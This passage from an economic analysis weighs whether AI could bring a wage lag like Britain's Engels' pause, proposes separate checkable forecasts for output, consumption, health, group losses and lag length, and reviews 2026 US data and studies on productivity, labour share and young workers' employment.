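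Full weight would mean that each case is as informative as an earlier AI boom in a modern democracy. That is hard to defend, because farming spread over thousands of years and population growth could absorb its gains, while in Britain output grew slowly and few people could vote. A quarter weight means that four such cases would count as much as one close parallel. It allows for these differences and for the way people selected the cases, but the evidence doesn't justify choosing a quarter rather than a tenth or a half.

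Whether Britain counts as a case of a lag depends on the measure and the dates. From 1790 to 1830, the real consumption wage clearly grew less than half as fast as output per worker. But in the data Crafts used, this was true in only three of the nine decades between 1770 and 1860, the 1790s, 1800s and 1820s. Labour's share of income, which is the relevant measure for whether owners took the gains, rose slightly between 1790 and 1830, so by that measure Britain had no lag.

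A forecaster who can't decide may split Britain's weight evenly between a and b. If farming still counts as a lag, the result is 2.375 ÷ 4.5, or 53%. The forecaster has good reason to split farming's weight the same way, because the fall in height was probably small and might have been zero.

A more serious problem is that growth was slow in all nine British decades. Output per worker rose by about 15% in the best of them, the 1830s. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, output is growing by about that much every year by 2030. A forecaster who uses Britain as evidence at all has to assume that fast growth would be shared the same way slow growth was.

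The two cases move the forecast by only a few percentage points under any of these weightings except the first. They are more useful for identifying what could go wrong, such as new jobs appearing far from the people who need them, than for estimating how likely it is.

### Five separate forecasts

A useful forecast gives separate probabilities for output, median consumption, health, losses to particular groups, and the length of any lag. A single answer to whether people will be better off would hide most of what mattered in Britain. Each statement should be precise enough to check later. The thresholds below are only examples.

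| Subject | A statement one could check after ten years | Britain, for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Output per head has risen by at least 40% | Output per worker rose by 20% in 1790–1830 |
| Median consumption | The median household's real consumption has grown less than half as fast | The real consumption wage rose by 5% in 1790–1830 |
| Health | Life expectancy is lower than at the start, at birth or at age 15 | Life expectancy at birth rose until 1800, then levelled off |
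| Group losses | People who worked in some large occupation at the start have lost a quarter of their real income | Hand spinners lost their work, and weavers' weekly pay fell by 59% in 1806–1820 |
| Duration | Median consumption has still not caught up ten years after that | Wages began to rise quickly in the 1830s, after some forty years |

These outcomes can occur in almost any combination. The median household could be healthy and richer while one occupation is ruined, or labour's share of income could fall while nearly everyone's consumption rises. Group losses are probably the most likely harm, because they need only one large occupation to do badly. To detect them, researchers have to follow the same people over time, because average pay in an occupation can look good if the workers who lost their jobs are no longer in it.

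The forecasts also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 40% chance that output rises this fast, and a 50% chance of a lag if it does. The chance of fast growth with a lag is then 20%. People who seem to disagree about whether workers will share the gains may instead disagree about whether there will be large gains.

A forecast should give a separate probability for how long a lag would last, because its length determines who recovers. A ten-year lag would take up part of a 25-year-old worker's career, but a 55-year-old might retire before it ended.

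### Pay and productivity in 2026

Current data from an economy that uses AI should soon matter more than either historical case. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, shows some signs of a gap between productivity and pay in the United States. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter, while real hourly pay rose by 0.7%. Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

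The pay figure is a real consumption wage, so part of the gap could come from diverging prices, as it did in Britain before 1830. But labour's share also fell, to a record low. This looks more like Allen's original account of Engels' pause than the later estimates, in which British workers kept roughly the same share.

It is too early to attribute the gap to AI. One year is a short period, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics has revised its estimate of that year's productivity growth from 2.1% to 2.4%. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947, so the rapid growth that forecasters ask about has not yet happened. Labour's share was also falling long before companies adopted generative AI.

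The other 47.3% of output includes interest, rent, some taxes and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, as well as profit. Spending on computers that soon become obsolete could therefore raise that share without making owners much richer.

Evidence on pay in particular occupations is thin. Edlich and Slok's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a study from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations before and after 2023, using records of how people use the AI model Claude. Real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, and employment showed no detectable change. Edlich and Slok suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. However, only 11 occupations counted as heavy users, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The 24.3% decline that the study found for service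 workers must therefore depend on a few occupations.

In the same report, Daron Acemoglu says there is still no convincing evidence that AI has significantly affected pay in any industry or group. The report also describes a comparison by David Autor and Neil Thompson that shows why exposure to a technology is a poor guide to its effect. Over forty years of computerisation, the number of accounting clerks fell by 32% while their pay rose by 39%, and the number of stock clerks rose by 175% while their pay fell by 13%. The effect depends on whether the technology takes over the expert or the routine part of a job. If it takes over the expert part, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

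### Young workers

The strongest evidence of harm so far concerns young people looking for work. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened*, studied payroll records for millions of Americans. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others:

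0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the comparison group. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. About half of the gap comes from growth in the comparison group. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and employment fell mainly in occupations where AI replaces human work. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and base pay hardly changed.

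This is nearly the reverse of the Apollo result, which was an effect on pay and none on jobs. The payroll study has far more data and separates out the age group most likely to be affected, so it deserves more weight. But *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, the full paper, presents the gap as an early warning rather than an estimate of what AI caused. The gap is smaller after adjusting for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and national surveys show smaller differences.

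*Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland study, supports the same conclusion. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. Unemployed workers in these occupations are taking longer to find work, though the rate of job loss has not risen.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no such effect on new graduates as a group. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had stopped searching or not yet begun.

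These findings can all be true. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and works in a café instead is missing from the programming payroll but is not unemployed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the four previous summers, so their baseline would partly hide harm that began in 2023. Evidence on what the missing young programmers and clerks now do, and what they earn, would settle the matter.

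Across the economy as a whole, Brynjolfsson and colleagues see no widespread job losses, and an October analysis by the Yale Budget Lab found no clear link between AI and employment, as reported in EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

### Readings that would change the forecast

The Economist names three signs that would make it take a repeat of Engels' pause more seriously: output per head growing faster than 2.5% a year while real wages stay weak, a jump in corporate profits, and heavy job losses in many industries. The first is the most informative, because slow wage growth in a slow economy has many ordinary causes. The table adds other measures.

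| Measure | Latest US reading | Would strengthen the analogy | Would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity and real pay | +2.4% and +0.7% over a year | Productivity speeds up for several years and pay does not | Pay catches up |
| Labour's share of output | 52.7% | It falls faster as firms use more AI | It recovers while productivity grows quickly |
| Employment gap for young exposed workers | 19% | It spreads to experienced workers, or the young settle in worse-paid jobs | It closes, or they find other work at similar pay |
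| Pay in exposed occupations | Studies disagree | Larger studies also find that it lags | Pay rises where workers use AI most |

The same reading can support one version of the analogy and count against another. If pay kept up with the prices of what firms produce but housing and energy became expensive, the AI transition would resemble Britain's in the newer estimates, where workers kept their share but could buy less with it. If labour's share fell quickly while output boomed, the outcome would be worse than anything in those estimates.

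Steady employment figures during an expansion are only weak evidence that the danger of job losses from AI has passed. The Economist notes that almost all the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during recessions, when firms had to cut costs to survive. A company may already have AI that could do much of its office work and still keep its staff until sales fall.
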